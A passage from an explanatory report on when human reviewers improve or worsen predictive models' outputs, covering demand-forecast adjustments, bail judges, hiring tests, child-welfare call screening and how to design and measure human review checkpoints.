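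*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* seems to contradict this. At another large retailer, managers helped when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high, and could do harm when stakeholders pressured them. The two studies may describe different kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can foresee random swings in daily sales, but a manager can know about a new competitor months before it appears in the data.

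The most recent overview, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, and upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm. The researchers found little sign that staff were using relevant information the software lacked. Staff seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. The data came from earlier studies, so they are weak evidence about the newest models, but better software would not by itself stop staff from responding to such cues.

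The 2025 car-parts experiment is the main evidence that staff adjustments can help. Its merchants had useful knowledge that earned the company money, especially on new products, where their changes cut the average squared error by more than half. Better models seem to have reduced, but not eliminated, the cases in which people can help.

### Adjustments after a visible failure

All of this concerns companies under normal conditions. After a forecasting failure, staff have just seen the model make expensive mistakes, which changes how they treat its next forecasts.

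In 2015, the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described a problem they called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had watched a model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In further experiments, published in 2018, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, and the size of the change they were allowed to make had little effect on their willingness.

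Later research has not settled how general the aversion is. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict*, note that people prefer human advice in many studies and algorithmic advice in others. Their full title indicates that such a preference doesn't predict whether people will act on the advice, so a questionnaire may be a poor way to measure trust. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical records of past predictions, attributed to an AI model, a human or a random device. A higher success rate changed people's beliefs most when they thought the forecaster was human. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that people are especially quick to judge machines, although people may react differently to success than to failure.

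The closest evidence from a working business supports the original finding. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combines two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Managers corrected errors from both systems but reacted more strongly to the AI's. The researchers think this is because people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed when it fails. Managers also made smaller adjustments as the AI system improved, so lost trust can return.

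Staff may not quickly stop making unnecessary adjustments after a forecasting failure. Fildes and Goodwin list a large error in the previous forecast among the things that prompt an adjustment, and a failure produces many such errors. In an older laboratory study, which Fildes and colleagues describe in their 2006 paper, people kept making unnecessary adjustments even while a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

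The car company's buyers know that the model's estimates were €700 too high, so they might get used to subtracting €700. If the repairs then reduce the error to €100, buyers who still subtract €700 would turn an estimate that is €100 too high into one that is €600 too low. More sellers would refuse the company's offers, and the company would not learn what their cars were worth. The buyers would see only that the cars they did buy made a good profit, and might take this as proof that they were right to distrust the model.

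The 2018 experiments suggest letting the buyers make small changes so that they don't reject the repaired model. But small changes are the least likely to help. If the lemonade manager could move a forecast by no more than 5 bottles, his average error over the four weeks would be about 16, hardly better than the model's 18, because he couldn't adjust enough for the roadworks. The limit could still be worthwhile if staff would otherwise ignore a good model. If they would have used it anyway, the company loses most of the benefit of their knowledge and still pays for the hours they spend on small changes.

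## What happens when people review scores about other people

Overrides of scores about people are harder for organisations and researchers to evaluate than overrides of sales forecasts. A shop soon learns what it sold, but a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have returned to court, and a recruiter doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Reviewers can also shift errors onto one group of people without changing overall accuracy.

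### Two tests of a person working with a model

Suppose a receptionist at the clinic predicts which patients will miss their appointments. On her own she predicts correctly for 70 of 100 patients, and the clinic's model does so for 80. The clinic then shows her the model's predictions and lets her override them. She corrects 10 of the model's 20 mistakes but also reverses 14 of its 80 correct predictions, so the final predictions are correct for 76 patients, which is better than she did alone but worse than the model did alone.

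Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it "human augmentation" when a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when they do better than either one alone. The receptionist example shows augmentation but not synergy.

When the law requires a person to decide and the only question is whether to show her a score, the easier test is the right one. It checks whether she decides better with the score than without it. An organisation that adds a human checkpoint to a model already in use needs the harder test of whether the reviewer and the model together decide better than the model alone, because its alternative is to run the model without the checkpoint.

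For a prediction with two possible answers, let p be the model's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and b the share of its correct answers that she reverses. Then

combined accuracy = p + (1 − p) × c − p × b

The reviewer therefore improves on the model only if c / b is greater than p / (1 − p). If the model is right 80% of the time, she must be more than 4 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. The receptionist was only 2.9 times as likely (50% / 17.5%). A more accurate model needs a much more discerning reviewer. If the model is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19.

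### The average result of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. The table compares people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

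| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Scoring people is a decision task, so the gain on creative tasks is little reassurance, and it could be due to chance. The last two rows matter more. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI.

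One study used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and the two together were right 90% of the time.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular checkpoint, because results varied widely between experiments. Many participants were students or people doing small paid tasks online. The harder test is also slightly unfair to the combination, because researchers compare it with the better of two measured results, which may be better partly by luck.

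Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (by 0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a result for the AI alone, so most of the research can't show whether a combination does better than both. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also excluded simple predictive models, so this is indirect evidence about risk scores, but the problem has evidently persisted with more capable AI.

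### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a faulty score comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using hundreds of items from public records. If a child's estimated risk of removal from home reaches 18 on this scale, the tool marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

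A technical fault then gave the tool wrong inputs for some families, often zeros in place of the recorded values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls.

When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, workers ordered an investigation in around 30% of cases if the score was correct or too high, but in almost 60% if it was too low. They seem to have been right to investigate more often when the score was too low. Among the investigated families in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

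Workers did not simply ignore the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that a correct score would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that the tool marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Reviewers may therefore catch errors in one direction much more reliably than in the other.

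The main weakness of the Allegheny study is that it analyzes past events rather than an experiment, so it can't show which feature of the workers' job helped them. It also defines a wrong score as one that differs from the properly calculated score, but even a properly calculated score may be wrong about a family.

Still, a plausible reason these workers coped better than the Dutch probation staff who used OxRec is that they had heard the call, could look up the family's records, and had done the job before the tool existed. The fault was in the tool's inputs, and the workers could quickly find the correct information. OxRec's worst fault was in its formula, which probation workers could not see from a client's file.

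Even in Allegheny, where workers compensated for wrong scores, they apparently did not identify what caused the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. But they also see a risk that workers would have trusted the displayed summary and stopped opening the original records.

### Hiring managers who overruled a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

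The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. The researchers measured how long the new employees stayed, which matters because the median worker in this business leaves after 99 days and spends the first weeks in paid training.

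Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires' stays were 6% to 7% shorter, or about six days for the median worker. The test seems to have been useful, but less so where exceptions were more common. Its introduction lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, and by about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

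The main weakness of the study by Hoffman and colleagues is that they could not see who was offered a job. A manager whose green applicants all turned her down would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when they looked only at groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this error is less likely. Greens whom managers first passed over and later hired stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

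The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the employees, and found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people. So the managers don't seem to have been trading loyalty for speed. But the study compares managers who overrule the test often with those who do so less. It doesn't show that a firm should forbid all exceptions, since the few made by a cautious manager could be good ones.

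### Bail judges and the defendants they didn't release

Bail decisions are a cleaner test because the judges' legal goal is narrow. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the eastern United States where bail judges must release most defendants while limiting "misconduct", meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The judges may not pursue other aims, such as punishment. An algorithm gives each defendant points for age, criminal record and current charges, and recommends release or detention.

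The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode it in 18% of cases.

A stricter judge will usually see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

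1. They found the score cutoff at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge.
2. They estimated how much misconduct there would be if everyone below that cutoff went free. Nobody can observe this directly, because judges detained some of those people. But the court's rota assigned cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 80%, 90% and 95% of the people below the cutoff see misconduct rates of 14%, 15% and 15.5%. The trend points to 16% if they had released everyone.
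3. They subtracted this estimate from the judge's actual misconduct rate.

At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The main weakness is the second step, which relies on extrapolation to estimate how people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. Other methods of extrapolating gave similar results. So did counting only missed court dates or only new arrests, which makes it less likely that the judges were good at preventing the kind of misconduct they cared about most. The judges also worked under difficult conditions. They usually decided before the hearing, using a written report that included some facts the algorithm didn't use, such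 as homelessness or signs of mental illness. But they had little chance to learn more. They typically asked the defendant no questions, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes.

### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They didn't override it more or less often than their colleagues, and they treated the information it used, such as prior arrests, in almost the same way. They were similar in age, politics and experience, though much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

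The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts outside the score. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's ability to pay, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. Court records fit these answers. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to demand money bail from defendants with the same score, while the better ones were about 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well.

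Weaker and better judges differed most strikingly after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, though such a case is almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do. The better judges' rate hardly changed. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the researchers sorted the judges by results that were partly due to luck.

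It is difficult to identify the best judges so that only they can override the score. An average judge in this study decided about 610 cases and released about 510 defendants. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone gives her measured rate a standard error of about 1.6 points (√(0.16 × 0.84 / 510)). The average gap is only 2.4 points, too small to identify a typical judge reliably with that much error, so Angelova and colleagues avoid evaluating individual judges.

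Studies of doctors also suggest that information beyond the score matters. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions made radiologists more likely to decide correctly, on average, only when they also received contextual information. In another study they cite, most departures from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. A third found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know more. The last two studies are only loosely comparable because they concern guidelines rather than risk scores.

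### Automation bias in practice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a reviewer overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a call screener closes a serious case that got a low score. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. According to research summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people are more likely to rely too heavily on a system when tasks are complex or time is short, and less likely to when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

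A recommendation can influence a reviewer even if it gives her no new information. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), the bank's article on algorithms and bail, stresses that judges changed their decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same.

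Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, she can point out that the algorithm recommended release. This differs from ordinary automation bias because the judge may have considered the case carefully and preferred the choice that was easier to defend. Training her to check the score more thoroughly wouldn't change that preference.

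The bail judges in the larger study overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so following recommendations too readily wasn't their main problem. A reviewer can fail by following bad recommendations or by rejecting good ones, and it's impossible to tell from a low override rate alone which mistake she is making.

### Does human review make decisions fairer?

In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to estimate the risk posed by criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's score. Seeing the score made their estimates more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone. They also responded to the score differently for Black and white defendants, which widened the gap between the two groups. A clear weakness of the experiment is that the participants weren't judges and their answers didn't affect whether anyone went to jail.

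Results from real decisions are mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study by Albright, which found that racial gaps in Kentucky bail decisions grew after judges began using a score. Judges in whiter counties followed the score more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. In Allegheny County, call screeners' use of the score changed racial gaps little. In the larger bail study, the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also did better on fairness.

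The largest experiment aimed directly at oversight comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some were advised by an AI that discriminated, others by one programmed to be fair.

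Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased system. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but were still affected by the participants' own prejudices. Changing the model therefore did more to reduce bias than having a person check it. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may not have seen correcting the bias as their job.

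These decisions were experimental and involved no real applicants. The 55% also doesn't measure how much the advice persuaded people, because they would often have made the same choice without it. The result is still plausible, because a recruiter who sees the system prefer one man to one woman can't tell whether it discriminates. The pattern appears only when someone compares recommendations for hundreds of similar men and women, and that comparison belongs in outcomes analysis rather than in the approval of single cases.

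### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments let officials use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that such rules can do harm. He reads the great majority of studies as showing that people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility.

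If he is right, a rule that requires oversight makes an algorithm look safe enough to adopt, although the promised protection doesn't work. It also shifts the blame for any harm to the official who approved the decision, while the vendor that built the system and the policymakers who chose it can say that a human was in charge.

OxRec fits this argument well. The probation worker's final say helped exempt the software from the European Union's ban on predicting crimes by profiling, but it stayed faulty for years while a person approved every report.

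Green does not propose simply removing the human reviewers. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and approve or reject it. Agencies should bear this burden of proof, but meeting it would be demanding because a new checkpoint has no record, so an agency would need to run a trial first.

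His reading of the evidence is convincing for average accuracy, on which the bail, hiring and laboratory studies mostly agree, but less so for rare breakdowns. The bail and hiring studies concern tools that worked as designed, whereas the Allegheny workers faced one that didn't. Suppose a reviewer lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points in a normal week but raises it by 30 points in a week when the data feed fails. She improves accuracy overall if the feed fails in more than 1 week in 16 (2 / 32), even though results from normal weeks alone would favor removing her. If the feed fails once in ten years, an automatic alarm on the data would be better protection.

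### The case for keeping a reviewer

*Humans in the Loop*, a legal paper, lists nine reasons for including a person in an automated decision, among them correcting errors and acting as a backstop when the system fails. It argues that policymakers should say which reasons they have in mind. The paper also raises some of the same concerns as Green. It gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control to a human moments before a crash, which sets that person up to fail and then take the blame.

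The simplest argument for review is that reviewers sometimes know a rare fact that the model doesn't account for. The clinic's model may give a patient a 5% chance of missing her appointment when the receptionist has just heard that she is in another hospital. The receptionist would be right to override that prediction. But facts this decisive are uncommon, so the argument supports letting reviewers override predictions only sparingly. If such facts turn up in 1 case in 50, a reviewer who relies on them alone will override about 2% of predictions, far fewer than the 18% that the bail judges overrode.

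People who receive a wrong decision also need someone who can change it. Australians have been arguing about this since November 2025, when aged care assessors began using the Integrated Assessment Tool for home care. An assessor visits or calls an older person and enters the findings, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels. The assessor can't change the result, even if she is sure it is wrong.

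A Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override was made before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Yet HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reported that official guidance from May 2025 still told assessors they could accept or adjust results. The government says the tool follows fixed rules and isn't AI, so it may not be a predictive model in the sense used here, but a person with unusual needs faces the same problem either way. Egan (2026) reported in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that the minister, Sam Rae, told parliament the algorithm relies on what assessors document. That answer is weak if the rules don't account for the relevant fact, even when an assessor documents it.

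HelloCare (2026) reported that by June 2026 there had been 989 requests for review, and that an opposition senator was promoting a bill to restore the override. The requests show that removing the assessor's override left a demand for human review, which the government had to meet later, after the older person had received the wrong amount or none. The number of requests doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, since some requests will be unfounded and many people with a poor result won't ask.

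Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved, because a court or a voter can question a judge but not a formula. It is doubtful that this accountability improves the judge's decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct changed little, so public scrutiny had made the judges more cautious but not noticeably more accurate, and they returned to their earlier behaviour soon afterwards.

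People may accept an algorithm more readily if someone can correct it. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 participants chose between advice from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust its recommendation. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, so the chance to adjust it reduced the accuracy of the decisions.

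That trade is awkward, but as with demand planners, it can still be worth making if staff would otherwise ignore a good model. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether she can see and understand the inputs. Their participants made the predictions themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether defendants, job applicants or patients are more willing to accept a score because a stranger had the power to change it.

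## Designing a human checkpoint and testing whether it works

In most of the override studies, people changed too many outputs that were already right, though some improved the results when they knew a fact the model lacked. The car company now wants its buyers to check the repaired model's offers. Its managers first have to decide which offers a buyer sees, because the same person can remove errors from one set of cases and add them to another. They then have to decide what information she gets and when, how long she has, what she may change and what she must record.

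### When a review removes more errors than it adds

Counting errors instead of accuracy turns the formula for the clinic's receptionist into a test of which cases are worth reviewing. Let p now be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, d the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and f the chance that she spoils a right one. Over n cases,

errors removed = n[pd − (1 − p)f]

A reviewer with a d of 60% and an f of 10% sounds quite good. Her results still depend on what she reviews.

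| Cases reviewed | Share wrong | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 difficult cases | 20% | 120 | 80 | 40 fewer errors |
| 1,000 random cases | 5% | 30 | 95 | 65 more errors |

She breaks even when p = f / (d + f), which here is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. If a smaller share of the outputs is wrong, the organisation would do better to leave them alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by specialists from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, calls for oversight that reduces the risks people introduce as well as those of the AI. Machines that recheck their own work have the same problem. In *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), a system that made a first diagnosis from an image and then sought more information corrected about 46% of its wrong answers but spoiled about 12% of its right ones, so it would break even if about 20% of its first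 answers were wrong.

Errors rarely cost the same in both directions. Let A be the money saved by correcting a wrong output, B the money lost by spoiling a right one, and c the cost of the reviewer's time per case. Review pays when pdA − (1 − p)fB is greater than c, so

break-even p = (fB + c) / (dA + fB)

Suppose the car company loses €700 on each offer that is too high, and €200 of profit when a buyer wrongly lowers a good offer and the seller walks away. At 12 minutes a case and €30 an hour, a review costs €6. The break-even share falls to about 6%. If the two losses were swapped, it would be 40%.

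*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for software that reads figures from documents. If an error costs L, a review costs c, and a field has a chance r of still being wrong after review, then review is worthwhile when the chance that the field is correct is below 1 − r − c/L. With r at 12% and a review costing €1, a field needs review below 86% if an error in it costs €50, but only below 68% if an error costs €5. A single cut-off would therefore waste time on some fields and miss errors in others. The value of r also depends on the cases reviewed, since it equals p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f. For the reviewer above, it is 16% on the difficult cases and 11.5% on the random ones.

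The company will run out of review time before it runs out of money. Reviewing 1,000 cases at 12 minutes each takes 200 hours, a week's work for five people, and in the difficult batch each error removed takes five hours of review. If the company can spare only two buyers that week, they can review 400 cases properly or give all 1,000 less than five minutes each. At that faster pace, the company can't assume that d is still 60%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for effective human review of software built and tested by AI, recommends leaving a decision out of the review queue if a competent reviewer would need more time than is available. It is then better to limit what the system may do alone. The car company could, for instance, cap its automatic offers at €15,000.

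### Choosing the cases

The simplest way to find the difficult cases is to use the model's uncertainty. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 weekly offers are wrong, and 30 of those 50 are among the 100 offers with the widest price intervals. Reviewing all 1,000 offers would take 200 hours and add 65 errors, while reviewing only the 100 with the widest intervals would take 20 hours and remove 11 errors.

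For a yes-or-no decision, the uncertain cases are those near the threshold, which need not be 50%. The clinic double-books above a 40% chance of a missed appointment, so a patient at 42% is a closer call than one at 50%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a way to choose a lower and an upper limit, within a fixed review budget, and send every case between them to people. The best range can be centred away from 50% and can extend further on one side of the threshold than the other.

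Sending a model's low-confidence answers to a person works only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 AI systems 750 questions about hospital records and had them state their confidence in each answer. Answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a person. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. But reaching 76% reliability would require review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not have known that GPT-5.4 needed a third more staff time.

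Nobody actually reviewed those answers. Chatrath and colleagues, who work for the AI company Scale AI, assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and calculated

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

Since the accepted answers were never 90% accurate as a group, no cut-off could bring the total above 90%. They also calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would reach its target. A manager can test whether the staff achieve it.

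Kidney allocation in the United States is a more detailed example. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors there in 2023 were never transplanted. Organ procurement organisations offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while the organisations wait for someone to accept it. They can save time by going outside the order, but this is unfair to the patients they skip. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built to recommend when to go outside the order.

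Two simple models estimate the chance that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. If that chance is below two-thirds, the system recommends departing from the offer order. The threshold, 1 / (1 + 0.5), assumes that a needless departure is half as bad as keeping to the order for a hard-to-place kidney. Each model produces a 99% confidence interval, and its result counts as clear only if the whole interval is on one side of two-thirds. If only one result is clear, the system follows it. If neither is clear, or both are clear but conflict, the system defers the case for review.

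Pollack and colleagues used XGBoost, a more complex model, in place of human reviewers, and also ran it on the other cases for comparison.

| Answers of the two simple models | Kidneys | Sent for review | Accuracy of the simple models | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear and the same | 17,121 (79.4%) | No | 85% | 85% |
| Only one clear | 3,060 (14.2%) | No | 57–61% | 65–66% |
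| Neither clear (1,043) or in conflict (350) | 1,393 (6.5%) | Yes | – | 70% |

The system automated 93.5% of decisions but did not send the hardest cases for review. Both kinds of model did worst on the kidneys for which only one answer was clear. A better rule might send those for review too, which would raise the share reviewed from 6.5% to about 21%. Whether that would help depends on how often specialists correct wrong recommendations and how often they overturn right ones, and nobody has measured either. "Accuracy" here means agreement with what surgeons and patients accepted in the past, which Pollack and colleagues stress is not the same as what they should have accepted.

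Disagreement between models can also be measured more finely. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, trained 100 versions of a model that were about equally accurate and differed only in random choices made during training. For each case, they calculated

consistency = distance of the average prediction from 50% − average change in the predictions when the input changes slightly

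Suppose three versions of a model give a case probabilities of 90%, 60% and 45%. The average is 65%, which is 15 points from 50%. If small changes to the input move the predictions by 6 points on average, subtracting those 6 points leaves a consistency of 9. That is below a cut-off of 25, so the case goes to a person. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, a single version left about 40% of its errors unreviewed. Three versions together left about 25%, and all 100 left about 15%. Combining ten versions achieved most of the improvement, so an organisation would need far fewer than 100.

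Neither method finds an error that every model makes with confidence. If three price models all treat a blank accident history as "no accidents", they will agree on a high price for a damaged car. The company therefore needs an alarm on its data, and should add some randomly chosen offers to the queue. With 80 hours a week, its buyers could review 320 selected offers and 80 random ones. If they change the random ones freely, they will add about five errors a week (80 × 0.065). They could instead record their opinion of each random offer and change it only when they find a decisive fact. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a study of payment screening, counts such checks on automated decisions as part of the reviewers' workload. A company that counts only the selected cases would hire too few reviewers.

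### What the reviewer sees, and when

To correct an error, a reviewer has to look in the right place, recognise what she finds, and make the right change. If she manages each step 85% of the time, d is 61%. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised AI agents whose work contained planted defects. In one task, the agent added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In 35 instances across the tasks, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but some missed it, and giving them more information would not have helped.

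Better displays sometimes help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court filings in debt cases with or without an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they needed by 24% to 34%. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display that spelled out an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The display would have looked like a success if the researchers had only asked participants whether they liked it. An organisation should therefore choose between displays by measuring d and f under each.

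For the car company, the obvious things to show are the photographs, recent sales of similar cars, and the inputs the model used, with blanks clearly marked. A buyer who sees only "€10,000" has little information to work with, but if she also sees "accident history: none received", she can phone the seller.

The reviewer could also record her own judgement before she sees the score. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this a condition of effective review, and suggests tracking how often reviewers do it and how often they then disagree with the model. Recording the judgement first should reduce the anchoring that the Dutch inspectors feared with OxRec, and show how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the score. It also gives the company two separate estimates, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give the model. If past cases show that averaging the two works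 best, software can do that.

But judging first takes longer, and people may cling to an answer once they have written it down. If the model is much more accurate than the reviewer, clinging to that answer could make the final decisions worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes the practice without testing it in an experiment. A sensible compromise is to require a first judgement in a random tenth of cases, which gives the company most of the information for a tenth of the extra time. The company can then compare final errors in that tenth with those in the rest to find out whether judging first helps.

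### Authority and records

A reviewer who needs her manager's permission for every change will make few changes, but one who can change anything may make too many decisions worse. The car company could let a buyer lower an offer on her own but require a colleague's agreement to raise one, because offering too much loses the company more money than offering too little. A call screener for child abuse reports might need the opposite rule, which would let her order an investigation on her own but require a second signature to close a serious case.

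A buyer who reviews the model's estimates also needs some authority beyond the individual cars she checks. If she finds four cars in one morning with blank accident histories and high estimates, correcting those four will not correct the offers she never sees. She should be able to stop automatic offers for such cars until an engineer has checked the data.

The company should already be storing the model's output and any override. For each review, it should also record the reviewer's first judgement (if she gave one), the time she took, and whether the case was selected for review or drawn at random. When she overrides the model, she should record whether she had a fact the model didn't have or a different opinion about the same facts. After a few months, the company can compare how the two kinds of override turned out. If only the overrides based on new facts improved the offers, it can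 restrict overrides to those.

### Does a second reader help?

Suppose two reviewers each have a d of 60% and an f of 10%, and make their mistakes independently. If either can change an output alone, they correct 84% of wrong outputs (1 − 0.4²) but spoil 19% of right ones (1 − 0.9²). If the company requires both to agree on a change, they correct 36% and spoil 1%.

| Rule | Errors removed per 1,000 cases, 20% wrong | Errors removed per 1,000 cases, 5% wrong | Hours for the first batch |
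|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 40 | −65 | 200 |
| Either may change the output | 16 | −139 | 360 |
| Both must agree on a change | 64 | 9 | 240 |

Requiring agreement is also cheaper than it sounds, because the second reader needs to see only the 200 cases that the first wants to change. (A few others should go to her as well, so that she can't assume every case she receives needs changing.)

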